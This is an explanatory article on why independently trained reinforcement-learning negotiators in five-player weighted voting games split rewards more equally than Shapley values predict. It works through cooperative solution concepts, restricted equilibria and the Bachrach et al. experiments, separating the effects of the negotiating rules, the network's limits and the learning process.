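# Why trained agents miss game-theoretic fair outcomes: limits of the network or effects of learning

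## What does it mean for trained agents to miss a fair outcome?

Game theorists have several formal answers to the old question of how people who earn something together should divide it. Computer scientists can now compare these answers with the behaviour of artificial agents, programs that start by bargaining more or less at random and improve through trial and error. The divisions the agents reach are often close to the formal answers but don't match them exactly.

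In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) had five agents form a team and split a reward. Each agent had a weight, and a team earned the reward only if its members' combined weight reached a threshold that no agent could reach alone. An agent with a large weight can complete many different teams, so theory predicts a large share for it. In the games with very unequal weights, the strong agents got more than the weak ones, but less than the theory predicted.

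### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

The prediction comes from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a characteristic function $v$, which gives the amount $v(C)$ that each possible team $C$ can earn. This definition doesn't specify who makes offers, in what order, or what happens after a refusal. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and $v(C)$ is 1 if the weights in $C$ add up to at least a fixed quota and 0 otherwise. Political scientists use these games to study parliaments, where each party's weight is its number of seats.

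Weights can be a poor measure of power. Bachrach and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat parliament with a quota of 50, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can govern together and none can govern alone, so the party with 2 seats is exactly as useful to a partner as a party with 49.

Lloyd Shapley published a measure that captures this in 1953. Imagine the players walking into a room one at a time, in random order. Each newcomer adds something, possibly nothing, to what the people in the room can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average of what that player adds, taken over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ players:

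$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big( v(S_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi(i)) \Big)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders and $S_\pi(i)$ is the set of players who arrive before player $i$. In a weighted voting game that all the players together can win, exactly one player's arrival in each order lifts the total to the quota. Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Payoff Machines*, call that player pivotal. A player's Shapley value is then the fraction of orders in which that player is pivotal, which is one third for each party in the parliament above.

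Why call an average of this kind fair? Shapley's case rests on axioms, and Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, works with a standard set of four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players earn together.
- Equal treatment, or symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every team get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any team gets nothing.
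- Additivity: if two games are combined into one by adding up what each team earns, a player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Neyman showed that they fix the value of a particular game even if they are assumed only for the games generated by adding and subtracting its subgames, rather than for every conceivable game. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Shapley value*, lists only three axioms because the first covers both efficiency and null players. Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend as a requirement of fairness, and anyone who rejects it can prefer a different division.

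### One game, counted out

Suppose five players have weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the quota is 1. Multiplying everything by five gives weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5, which makes the counting easier. The players can be ordered in 120 ways.

A small player is pivotal only if the players already present have a combined weight of 4, while a large player is pivotal if that weight is 3 or 4. For each group that could already be present, we multiply the number of orders in which its members could have arrived by the number of orders in which the remaining players could follow.

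| Arriving player | Already present | Such groups | Orders for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Both large players | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |
| Small | One large, two small | 2 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 12 |
| Large | Other large, one small | 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 12 |
| Large | Three small | 1 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 |
| Large | Other large, two small | 3 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 18 |

Each small player is pivotal in 16 of the 120 orders, so its Shapley value is 0.133. Each large player is pivotal in 36, so its value is 0.3. Together these account for all the orders, since two times 36 plus three times 16 is 120. A large player has twice the weight of a small one and 2.25 times the value. Bachrach and colleagues analyse the same game but print the small players' value as 13.333, which is evidently a percentage, although the other values are fractions.

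### Other fair solutions give other answers

The Banzhaf index counts teams, whereas the Shapley value counts the orders in which players can join. For any player, the other four can form 16 teams, including the empty one. A large player would turn 7 of these from losing to winning by joining, and a small player would turn 3, so their indices are 7/16 = 0.4375 and 3/16 = 0.1875. The indices of all five players add up to more than 1, which violates efficiency, so they have to be rescaled before they can be used to divide the payoff.

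The core is the set of stable divisions, meaning those that no group of players could improve on by leaving. In the five-player game it is empty. Any four players can win without the fifth, so a stable division would have to give those four the whole reward and the fifth nothing. The same argument applies to each player, so every share would have to be zero, but the shares must add up to 1. When the core is empty, game theorists use the least core, which minimizes the largest incentive to leave. In this game it gives shares exactly proportional to the weights.

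The Nash bargaining solution applies when all players must agree and each player $i$ otherwise gets a fallback payoff $d_i$. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over their fallbacks, $\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff from the agreement. If two people divide one unit and both get nothing without agreement, the product is $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the first person's share, and it is largest when $x$ is one half. If the first person has a fallback of 0.2, the product becomes $(x-0.2)(1-x)$ and that person's share rises to 0.6.

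The fair outcome also depends on the players' attitudes to risk. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which both fallbacks are zero and the second person is risk averse, valuing a share at its square root. The Nash solution gives the first person two thirds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives both people the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, which leaves the first person with 0.618.

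One can force the five-player game into this mould by supposing that all five must agree or get nothing, and that each values the reward in proportion to its size. The Nash solution is then an equal split. That reading throws away the strong players' advantage, which comes entirely from the smaller teams they could join. Still, it puts the spread of answers in view:

| Solution | Each large player | Each small player |
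|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.300 | 0.133 |
| Banzhaf index, rescaled | 0.304 | 0.130 |
| Least core | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Nash bargaining solution, all five must agree | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The choice of fair solution can matter much more than the first three rows suggest. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two people each own a left glove, a third owns a right glove, and only a matching pair has any value. The Shapley value gives the right glove's owner two thirds of that value, while the only division in the core gives that person all of it. If trained agents settled on 0.9 for the owner, the result would be too unequal by the Shapley value and too equal by the core. A claim that agents missed the fair outcome therefore has to name the fair solution it uses.

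Players can also end up far from the fair benchmark without making a mistake, as in the ultimatum game. Its protocol, or set of negotiating rules, allows only one offer. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, either accepts that division or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. The usual fair benchmark is an equal split, which is also the Nash bargaining solution if both players value money in the same way. But a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this and has 20 coins to divide will offer 1 and keep 19.

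### How agents learn to bargain

An agent can be trained without the formulas above. It has a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In a negotiation, it might observe everyone's weights, the quota and the current offer, and then accept, refuse or make its own offer. A neural network computes the policy, and training changes the adjustable numbers inside the network, which are confusingly also called weights.

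In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, collects whatever reward the negotiation yields, and shifts its policy towards actions that have led to more. It tries to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ below 1, a late agreement is worth less than an early one. The sum doesn't include other players' shares, so a selfish agent ends up with exactly its Shapley value only if the others' behaviour makes holding out for more unprofitable.

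Bachrach and colleagues used independent learning, in which each agent updates on its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this treatment is exact only while the other agents keep their policies fixed, and in simultaneous training all the policies change. The resulting drift is called non-stationarity. Suppose a small player accepts 1 coin out of 20 early in training, and its larger neighbours learn to offer 1 coin. If the small player later starts to refuse, the neighbours' policy is out of date, and so are any stored records of past games from which they might still be learning.

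### What a network can represent and what training finds

The representational capacity of a network is the set of functions, or policies, that it can compute for some setting of its weights, regardless of how that setting might be found. Learning dynamics are the path that the policies take in training, which depends on the algorithm, how the agents explore, where they start and the other learners. Training may never come near a policy that the network could easily represent.

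Researchers who study networks outside games make the same distinction between what a network can represent and what it can learn. In *Representational Capacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Bermeitinger, Hrycej and Handschuh cite theoretical evidence that deep networks can represent some mappings more efficiently than shallow ones, and ask whether numerical training can find those representations. *Model Capacity*, a set of study notes, uses the term "effective capacity" for the part of a network's representational capacity that the optimiser can reach.

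What a network can learn also depends on its training signal. A network trained directly on correct Shapley values receives the size of its error for every player in every game. A bargaining agent receives only a measure of how well a whole sequence of offers and replies turned out, which doesn't identify the move that was a mistake. The same network could do well on the first task and badly on the second, and the failure would not be evidence that it lacked capacity.

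Two toy games in Garrido-Merchán's monograph each isolate one of the two kinds of failure, though neither game is about fairness. In the first, a fully cooperative game, two agents share a payoff of 8 if both choose the first action, 0 if both choose the second, and −12 if they choose differently. Some multi-agent methods require the joint payoff to be a sum of one number per agent. No such sum fits these payoffs. The best fit is off by 8 for every pair of actions, and more data will not improve it.

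The second game is the stag hunt, a coordination problem. Two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 regardless, and one who goes for the stag alone gets 1. Garrido-Merchán computes what happens when the hunters revise their choices one at a time and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are rare enough, both hunt hares 99.995 per cent of the time, because the hare is the safer choice against an unreliable partner. A bigger network would not change this result, since any network can already represent a policy as simple as "always hunt the stag".

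### Reading the gap off a plot

To compare agents with the Shapley value, Bachrach and colleagues let them play each game many times and averaged what each player won. Each player in each game is a point on a plot, with the Shapley value on the horizontal axis and the player's average share of the winnings on the vertical axis. If agents matched the prediction exactly, all points would lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The trend line through the actual points may have a different slope from the diagonal, and the points may scatter around the trend line. Slope and scatter describe different aspects of the agents' behaviour and should be interpreted separately.

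The slope of the trend line measures how shares systematically depart from Shapley values. In five-player games that always end in agreement, the average Shapley value and the average share are both 0.2, so a least-squares line must pass through that point. With an illustrative slope of 0.7, a large player from the example above would get about 0.27 instead of its Shapley value of 0.30, and a small player would get about 0.153 instead of 0.133. A slope below one therefore means that outcomes are more equal than predicted, while a slope above one would mean that strong players took more than their Shapley value.

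Scatter is the variation that the trend line doesn't account for, where players with the same Shapley value got different shares. Some of it is chance, which more games and training runs would average out. The rest can reflect something that affects bargaining but not the Shapley value, such as the rules for making offers. Many studies report the correlation coefficient, which measures how tightly the points follow a line but not how steeply the line rises. If every share were exactly halfway between 0.2 and the player's Shapley value, the correlation would be 1 but the slope would be only 0.5.

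Failed negotiations can also flatten the slope. Suppose agents divide every reward exactly by the Shapley value, but one negotiation in ten fails and nobody receives anything. Every player's expected share falls by a tenth, and the slope drops to 0.9, although the division is as unequal as before. This line is recognizable because it passes through the origin and below the point (0.2, 0.2). Dividing each share by the total that the players received removes the effect. Ordinary noise in the shares should not flatten the line on average, because the values on the horizontal axis come from an exact calculation.

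The choice of games also matters. If the players are all about equally powerful, their Shapley values are all close to 0.2. The points then cluster in one spot near the diagonal, and lines with quite different slopes fit them almost equally well.

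## Which causes could produce the gap, and what would each predict?

Bachrach and colleagues list three possible causes for the deviation in their games: the network's representational capacity, an "optimization error", and the dynamics of several agents learning at once. Their optimization error mixes two problems. The protocol under which the agents maximise their own reward may never have favoured the Shapley value, and a good policy for that protocol may be hard for a network to express. One can separate these two problems by placing two more outcomes between the fair solution and what the agents do.

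In a protocol equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone under the given protocol. In a restricted equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another policy that its own network can represent. Let $F$ be a player's share under the fair solution, $E$ its share in the protocol equilibrium, $R$ its share in the restricted equilibrium and $O$ the average share it obtains after training. Then

$$F - O = \underbrace{(F - E)}_{\text{rules}} + \underbrace{(E - R)}_{\text{network}} + \underbrace{(R - O)}_{\text{learning}}$$

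In an example with invented numbers, a strong player's fair share is 0.30, but the protocol slightly favours strong players and its equilibrium gives 0.32. The best outcome that limited networks can sustain against each other gives 0.29, and training ends at 0.27. The gap of 0.03 is the sum of −0.02 from the rules, 0.03 from the network and 0.02 from learning. Measuring only the total would not reveal that the rules favoured the player, or that the network alone reduced the player's share by as much as the whole gap.

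### Why the sum is not unique

The split depends on which equilibrium one picks, and a game can have several. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) uses Bach or Stravinsky, a standard matrix game about coordination rather than fairness. Two people each choose a concert. If they choose different concerts, both get 0. If they choose the same one, the person who prefers that composer gets 2 and the other gets 1. The game has three equilibria: both choose Bach, both choose Stravinsky, or each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. The Bach lover's expected payoffs are 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively. With a binding agreement to toss a coin, the Nash bargaining solution would give each person an expected 1.5. Subtracting the equilibrium payoffs from 1.5 gives a rules term of −0.5, 0.5 or 0.83 for the Bach lover, and the payoffs don't determine which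 is correct.

The split between network limits and learning also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose that, in the invented example, someone replaces the networks with lookup tables and trains them in the same way, and the strong player ends up with 0.28. Removing the network's limits has raised the share by only 0.01, although $E - R$ was 0.03, and the remaining 0.04 between 0.28 and the protocol equilibrium counts as learning. Both splits add up to 0.05, but they differ because the limits of a network and the faults of its training interact. An experimenter who swaps the network but keeps the training will always measure the second split, which here attributes 0.01 to the network.

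The last difficulty is that $R$ may not exist at all.

### Equilibria among limited agents

Bowling and Veloso work with stochastic games, in which the players' joint actions determine both their rewards and the next state. A policy $\pi_i$ gives player $i$'s probability of taking each action in each state. Let $\overline{\Pi}_i$ be the set of policies available to a limited player, and let $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be the player's expected long-run reward when the others play $\pi_{-i}$. A restricted best response is any available policy that does at least as well as every other available one:

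$$\overline{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \{\pi_i \in \overline{\Pi}_i : V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \text{ for all } \pi_i' \in \overline{\Pi}_i\}$$

In a restricted equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' among the policies that player can play. The definition covers networks with too few parameters and agents that cannot tell two situations apart. It also covers compulsory exploration, since an agent that must occasionally try every action cannot play some policies. In explaining the gap, however, exploration belongs with learning, because no change to the network would remove it.

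One also has to decide which deviations count. *On characterization and existence of a constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) covers a related solution concept under constraints, and the definition there depends on whether players may deviate at random or only deterministically.

If the limited players can still represent an ordinary equilibrium, it remains an equilibrium among them, because removing alternatives cannot give any player a better one. But limits can also create new equilibria by removing policies that a player would have gained by switching to. Showing that a network can represent the protocol equilibrium therefore does not show that its agents will reach it.

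A limitation can even help the player who has it. If the Bach lover can only choose Bach, the other person does best to choose Bach too, and the Bach lover gets 2. Bowling and Veloso note that this cannot happen in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, or in team games, where everyone gets the same reward. But it can happen in bargaining. If the responder's network in the 20-coin ultimatum game cannot represent accepting fewer than 5 coins, the proposer does best to offer 5. The responder gets only 1 in the protocol equilibrium, so the network's defect moves the outcome closer to the equal split.

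### When no restricted equilibrium exists

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. If both players must choose a fixed action, at least one would rather switch in each of the nine possible pairs. Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of every action and then takes the best one, has this limitation however big its network is. Bowling and Veloso point out that two Q-learners therefore cannot converge in such a game.

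Allowing mixtures makes a set of policies convex, which means that for any two policies in the set, every weighted average of their action probabilities is also in it. Convexity guarantees a restricted equilibrium in a matrix game, which has a single state. Bowling and Veloso's main counterexample shows that it does not always do so in games with several states.

The counterexample is a zero-sum game with a start state, a left state and a right state. In the start state, the column player chooses L or R. This usually leads to the state of the same name, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it leads to the other one. In the left and right states, the row player chooses U or D while the column player again chooses L or R. The row player wins 1 in the left state if the choices are D and R, and in the right state if they are U and L. Every other outcome is worth 0. Play then returns to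 the start state. Without limits, the column player can avoid any loss by choosing L in the left state and R in the right state.

Now require each player to use the same probabilities in every state. This set of policies is convex. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the column player always chooses L, it loses only when chance sends it to the right state and the row player chooses U. If it always chooses R, it loses only when chance sends it to the left state and the row player chooses D.
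2. Mixing L and R is worse than either, because the column player will often arrive in one state and then choose the letter that loses there.
3. The column player therefore always chooses L if U is less likely than D, and always R if U is more likely. If they are equally likely, it can choose either, but it still must not mix.
4. Against a column player who always chooses L, the row player does best with U. The column player should then switch to R, the row player to D, and the column player back to L.

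The cycle has no resting point, so there is no restricted equilibrium. The restriction that causes this resembles the one on a small network that must use the same weights in many situations, so that changing its behaviour in one situation changes it in the others.

Bowling and Veloso trace the failure to the best responses. When U and D are equally likely, "always L" and "always R" are both optimal but their average is not. They prove that a restricted equilibrium exists whenever the available policies form a convex set and the best responses to any given behaviour do too. From this they derive conditions that are easier to check. With discounted rewards, a restricted equilibrium exists if each player can adjust its probabilities in every state independently, within a convex set for that state. If no player's action affects the next state, a convex set of policies is enough. If one player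 alone controls the next state and rewards are discounted, only that player needs to be able to adjust each state independently. Team games need no convexity, because the available combination of policies with the highest common reward is an equilibrium.

Negotiating networks don't meet any of these conditions. Accepting or refusing an offer determines whether the negotiation continues, several players make that choice, and their rewards conflict. A lookup table does meet the condition of independent adjustment, since each entry can change without affecting the rest. But the policies a neural network can compute are generally not independent across states and need not form a convex set. A restricted equilibrium may still exist for a particular network and game, but no theorem in the paper guarantees it. If none exists, only the combined difference $E - O$ is defined, and separating the effects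 of the network and learning requires an experiment that changes one of them.

Bowling and Veloso also tested whether learning finds restricted equilibria when they exist. They used matrix games, again unrelated to fairness, and an algorithm called WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its learning rate to allow for the other agent's learning. In rock-paper-scissors, two unlimited learners converged to playing each action a third of the time. Bowling and Veloso then forced one player to choose paper exactly half the time, without telling the opponent. The limited player converged to rock a third of the time and scissors a sixth, while the opponent stopped playing rock and chose scissors twice as often as paper. These frequencies matched the restricted equilibrium they had calculated. The limited player's average payoff fell from 0 to −1/6. Because training reached the restricted equilibrium, this loss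 came entirely from the limitation rather than from learning.

They got a similar result in Colonel Blotto, where players divide regiments between two battlefields. A player with four regiments against three had an expected payoff of 14/9, which fell to 0 when it had to place two of its four at random. Learning also converged much sooner with this restriction, so a smaller set of policies can increase the network term while reducing the learning term. These experiments worked under favourable conditions: a single state, very small learning rates, many repetitions, and a restriction chosen by the experimenters. Nobody has a comparable list of the policies that a negotiating network cannot represent, so $R$ is hard to calculate even when it exists.

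### Five ways in which learning can fall short

The learning term combines several faults that call for different remedies.

A weak reward signal can leave an agent unable to tell a good move from a slightly worse one. If an agent's winnings vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 4 coins, it needs 1,600 games in which it took the same action in a comparable situation to estimate that action's average return with a standard error of 0.1 coins. If the average returns of two offers differ by less than 0.1 coins, the agent may never learn which is better.

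Insufficient exploration means that the agent rarely tries the better action. Five players can divide 20 coins in 10,626 ways. An agent that settles early on a few acceptable offers gets no information about the rest, and one that accepts every low offer never learns what refusing would have earned it.

Partners who change their policies as they learn can keep the agents from settling on stable policies, even if each agent learns well. Bachrach and colleagues warn that their agents may cycle through policies because their game has more than two players and is not zero-sum. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues study policy-gradient methods, which change a policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. They give counterexamples in which these learners fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium even when they start near it. Their games have continuous actions and do not involve dividing anything.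 *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* describes convergence as poorly understood outside special classes such as two-player zero-sum games.

Agents may also settle on an equilibrium far from the fair solution even when another is close to it. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) reports that the class of games it defines can produce fair equilibria in repeated games. Independent learners have no reason to prefer such an equilibrium for its fairness. As in the stag hunt, early mistakes and the risks of each choice can determine which equilibrium they reach.

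Finally, training may stop too early. In the five-player game with two large and three small players, 9,234 of the 10,626 divisions give coins to a team that can win. If agents proposed these 9,234 at random and all were equally likely to succeed, a large player would get 0.207 on average and a small one 0.195, compared with Shapley values of 0.300 and 0.133. Agents that start with roughly random offers therefore start with nearly equal shares. If training stops while they are still moving towards an unequal equilibrium, the outcome is more equal than the theory predicts. Bachrach and colleagues found this pattern, but other causes can also produce it.

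### What each cause predicts

The table shows what should happen to the gap if only one cause is at work and the number of training games stays the same. The exception is freezing the partners, where the experimenter fixes their trained policies, continues to train one agent, and checks whether that agent earns more.

| Cause | Larger network | Fair solution as input | Lookup table | Frozen partners | New protocol |
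|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays | Earns no more | Shares follow the new equilibrium |
| Network | Shrinks | Shrinks or stays | Disappears | Earns no more | May change |
| Weak reward signal | Stays | May shrink | Stays or grows | Earns more, slowly | Shrinks if rewards become clearer |
| Too little exploration | Stays | Stays | Stays or grows | Earns no more | Shrinks if there are fewer offers |
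| Moving partners | Stays | Stays | Stays | Earns more | May change |
| Choice of equilibrium | May shift | May shift | May shift | Earns no more | Disappears if only a fair equilibrium remains |
| Stopping early | May shift | May shrink | Likely grows | Earns more | May change |

A larger network can represent more policies, so it should shrink a gap caused by a missing policy. It does not fix problems caused by the rules, noisy rewards, offers that agents fail to try or partners that change. But it also changes the starting point and pace of training, so agents that stopped too early may get further in the same number of games, and agents in a game with several equilibria may settle on a different one. A smaller gap could therefore mean that the original network could not represent the policy, that training stopped too early, or that the agents had settled on an unfair equilibrium.

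Giving agents the fair solution as an extra input should help if their network could not work out which players are strong, but not if it could not turn that knowledge into offers and replies. The input may also reduce how much the agents have to learn when the reward signal is weak or training is short, and it may give them a common reference point when there are several equilibria. It doesn't change what the rules reward, make agents try new offers, or stop their partners' behavior from changing during training. If the gap remains, the rules, limited exploration and changing partners are all still possible explanations.

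Replacing the network with a lookup table removes approximation error without changing the rules or how the partners learn. But a plain table needs more data because it has to learn each entry separately, whereas a network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Needing more data can worsen the effects of a weak signal, poor exploration or stopping training early. Losing that generalisation can also lead the agents to a different equilibrium. The gap can therefore look unchanged if the table removes one cause but aggravates another.

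If an agent keeps training while its partners are frozen, four of the causes predict no improvement. If the rules or the choice of equilibrium caused the gap, the agent is already at a protocol equilibrium and cannot earn more. An agent limited by its network has no better policy available, and one that explores too little will keep missing the better offers. The other three causes predict improvement. An agent that had been adapting to changing partners should improve once they stop changing. An agent with a weak signal should improve slowly, because old results stay valid and can accumulate. An agent that stopped training early should improve because it gets more training. Giving all the agents the same extra training without freezing any of them would separate this last effect from the effect of changing partners.

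A new protocol could affect every row. It may require a policy that is easier or harder to represent, make the rewards clearer, shorten the list of offers, make the partners' behavior more stable, remove some of the equilibria or reduce the training needed. Only the explanation based on the rules predicts a particular size and direction for the change, which researchers can calculate from the equilibria of the two protocols before training any agents.

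## What did the negotiation experiment that posed the question find?

Bachrach and colleagues had agents negotiate in five-player weighted voting games under two protocols. Shapley values depend only on the weights and the quota, so they are the same under both protocols. The agents got no reward for dividing fairly.

### Two protocols for the same game

In Propose-Accept, the simpler protocol, a randomly chosen player starts each round by proposing how to divide the reward in whole coins. The proposed team is everyone who would get at least one coin, and its combined weight must reach the quota. The other members then accept or decline. If all accept, they receive their coins and the game ends. If anyone declines, the game either continues to another round, with a fixed probability, or ends with nothing for anyone. A player who declines a poor offer therefore risks the game ending or the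 next proposer leaving it out.

Team Patches takes place on a grid of 15 by 15 squares with a few coloured patches. Players walk around, and those on the same patch form a potential team. Each player sets a demand, the number of coins it wants for joining, and nobody makes proposals. The game ends when the players on some patch have enough total weight to meet the quota and their demands add up to no more than the reward. In one example, the weights are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the quota is 15 and the reward is 7 coins. The players with weights 7 and 8 share a patch and demand 3 and 4 coins, so they win. The players with weights 6 and 9 also meet the quota, but they demand 4 coins each, and the total is one coin more than the reward. After 100 steps without agreement, everyone gets nothing.

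The agents in the two games also learned by different methods. In Propose-Accept, each agent used SARSA(λ), which estimates the reward that will follow each possible move and corrects the estimate as the game unfolds. The parameter λ controls how quickly credit for a reward reaches earlier moves. At the chosen value of 0.1, most of the credit goes to the last move, and the estimates for earlier moves improve over many games. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units computed the estimates. The Team Patches agents used an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network chooses moves and another predicts the reward, so the agent can tell whether a move turned out better than expected. Their network processed the view of the grid with a small convolutional layer, followed by two layers of 32 units.

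### The boards

Bachrach and colleagues call a set of weights and a quota a board. Every board had a quota of 15 and five weights drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a variance of 1. Three players of weight 6 total 18 and two total only 12, so on a typical board any three players can win and no two can, which makes all five equally powerful. By a rough calculation, this holds for about seven in ten randomly drawn boards.

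Such boards reveal nothing about how agents respond to power, so the experimenters left them out. On nearly all the others, either the strongest two players can win by themselves or the weakest three can't. For example, with weights of 8, 7, 5, 5 and 5, the two large players can win together, and so can any three players. A small player is pivotal only if it arrives third and the two before it are not both large. This happens in 20 of the 120 orders, so its Shapley value is 0.167, against 0.25 for a large player. Even agents that ignored power and averaged 0.2 each would miss the large players' Shapley values by only 0.05 on this board.

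The agents trained for 500,000 games. The paper's general setup has 150 boards for training and 50 for testing, but the comparison with the Shapley value uses a set of 20, which puts 100 points on the plot. It is unclear from the paper whether the agents in that comparison also trained on those 20 boards. If they did, they played each board about 25,000 times. With 150 training boards, they would have played each about 3,300 times.

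### Did the agents negotiate well at all?

Bachrach and colleagues compared the agents with hand-written bots in Propose-Accept before comparing them with theory. One bot picks a winning team at random and offers each member a share of the reward proportional to its weight. Another does the same with Shapley values. The experimenters trained some groups of five learning agents and others of four learning agents and a bot. The weight-based bot won 0.178 of the reward on average and the Shapley-based bot 0.185, while a learning agent in the same position won 0.203.

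The last figure can't be right as an average over all five positions, because five shares of 0.203 add up to 1.015. The learning agents' real advantage is probably a little smaller than printed. An average so close to 0.2 still suggests that nearly all their negotiations ended in agreement, so failed games probably explain little of the gap.

Much of the Shapley-based bot's shortfall in winnings may come from needless refusals, so the result doesn't show that claiming one's fair share is a poor strategy under this protocol. The bot turns down half of the offers that exactly match its own target, and it has only a 62 per cent chance of accepting an offer that exceeds the target by a tenth of the reward.

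### Shares follow power, but not far enough

In both environments, most of the players' average shares were close to their Shapley values. The agents deviated most on boards with large differences in power. There the strong players won more than the weak ones, but less than their Shapley values, and the weak players won more than theirs. Since the two environments used different algorithms, networks and protocols, the pattern probably doesn't depend on any one of these, but both environments used independent learning and the same kind of boards.

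Each point is an average over 200 separately trained groups of agents in Propose-Accept and 100 in Team Patches. A player's average share is how often it gets into the winning team times the average reward it receives when it does. A strong player with a Shapley value of 0.30 might earn that share by being in the team 60 per cent of the time and taking half the reward. Its share would fall to 0.27 if others passed it over more often, so that it was in the team only 54 per cent of the time, or if it settled for 45 per cent of the reward. Bachrach and colleagues report only the product, so readers can't tell which of the two happened.

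They then repeated the Propose-Accept comparison, this time including the equal boards. The points clustered around 0.2 and the fit improved, as it would have even for agents that ignored power.

Averaging over groups can also hide unfairness within each group. Suppose that on an equal board four players learn never to invite the fifth, every proposer keeps half the reward, and everyone accepts at once. The fifth player then wins only when it is the proposer, so its average share is 0.1. If the excluded player differs from group to group, all five players can still average 0.2 over the 200 groups.

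Bachrach and colleagues report that the weights had a standard deviation of 1.65 on the original boards and 1.1 on the new ones. The second figure is close to what a variance of 1 implies. Leaving out equal boards increases the standard deviation, but only to about 1.3 by a rough estimate. The boards behind the main result may therefore have been more unequal than the description suggests.

In Team Patches, the experimenters also varied a player's starting position, which the Shapley value ignores. They reduced the number of patches to two and started the player with the largest weight between 0 and 10 squares from the nearest patch, while the others always started fairly close to one. When the strong player started at a patch, it could begin negotiating before the others and won a large share. As the distance grew, the others had more time to form a team without it, and its share dropped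 considerably. Its Shapley value stayed the same because the weights and the quota had not changed. If the starting point changes what a player can get, no policy, however well learned, could match the Shapley value at every starting point. But nobody has calculated the equilibrium of Team Patches, so the size of this effect on the original gap is unknown.

### The supervised test

Bachrach and colleagues then asked whether the gap came from what their networks could represent or from how the agents learned. They worried about representation because calculating Shapley values in weighted voting games is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for all large games. A network might therefore be unable to calculate them, leaving the agents without an estimate of their own strength.

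To test whether the network could learn the Shapley values, the experimenters generated 3,000 different boards and calculated the values for each. They then used supervised learning to train a small network, with three layers and 20 hidden units, to predict the five values from the weights and the quota. They fitted it to 80 per cent of the boards by minimising the squared error and tested it on the rest. Its predictions on the unseen boards were closer to the Shapley values than the agents' shares had been.

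This is good evidence that a network of modest size can work out which players are strong. The result is unsurprising, since NP-hardness concerns games with many players and five players can arrive in only 120 orders. The agents' network was much larger, with 8,192 connections between its hidden layers alone, compared with at most 800 in the supervised network if each of its layers had 20 units.

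### The given-answer test

For the given-answer test, Bachrach and colleagues repeated the Propose-Accept experiment with one change. The agents observed the Shapley values of all five players at every step, so they no longer had to work out each player's strength from the weights.

With the extra input, the agents' shares on the unequal boards were still more equal than the Shapley values. If the agents had deviated because they misjudged their own strength, the input should have brought their shares closer to those values.

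Bachrach and colleagues state flatly in their introduction that a lack of network capacity is not the cause. They are more careful when discussing the tests, claiming only "some evidence" that the cause is not the agents' inability to judge their relative power. They leave two explanations open. The agents may have failed to find strong policies for the protocol, or simultaneous learning may have led them to a different outcome.

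### What do the two tests establish?

The more careful conclusion is the better one, because estimating power is only part of what a negotiating network has to do.

| | Supervised network | Propose-Accept agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 hidden units | Three hidden layers of 64 units |
| Output | Five Shapley values | Estimated return from each move |
| Training signal | The correct value for every player | The agent's own winnings |
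| Training boards | 2,400 | 150, or possibly 20 |

A proposer's network has to rank thousands of possible divisions, and the best one depends on the least that each partner will accept. If a partner accepts 4 coins but refuses 3, the value of an offer changes abruptly between 3 and 4. A network that smooths over such jumps will make poor offers even with exact Shapley values. The supervised test doesn't require the network to rank offers in this way, and the given-answer test doesn't remove this difficulty. The network may therefore still be limited in which policies it can represent, although its size makes this less likely.

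The supervised network also trained on at least 16 times as many boards as the agents did. An agent trained on only 150 boards may estimate power poorly on a new one because it has had too few examples. Training the supervised network on the agents' boards would have tested this. The omission is less serious because the agents in the given-answer test did not have to estimate power.

Bachrach and colleagues show their fits only as plots, with no slopes or errors, so it is unclear how much the extra input helped. Suppose the slope of the trend line rose from 0.7 to 0.8, which would remove a third of the gap. On the board with weights 8, 7, 5, 5 and 5, each large player's share would rise only from 0.235 to 0.240. A reader comparing two scatter plots could easily miss that change, so "the same pattern" does not rule out a partial effect. A plot can also make the supervised network look more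 accurate than it is. A network that answered 0.2 for every player on that board would have a mean squared error of only 0.0017, so a small error would mean little without that baseline.

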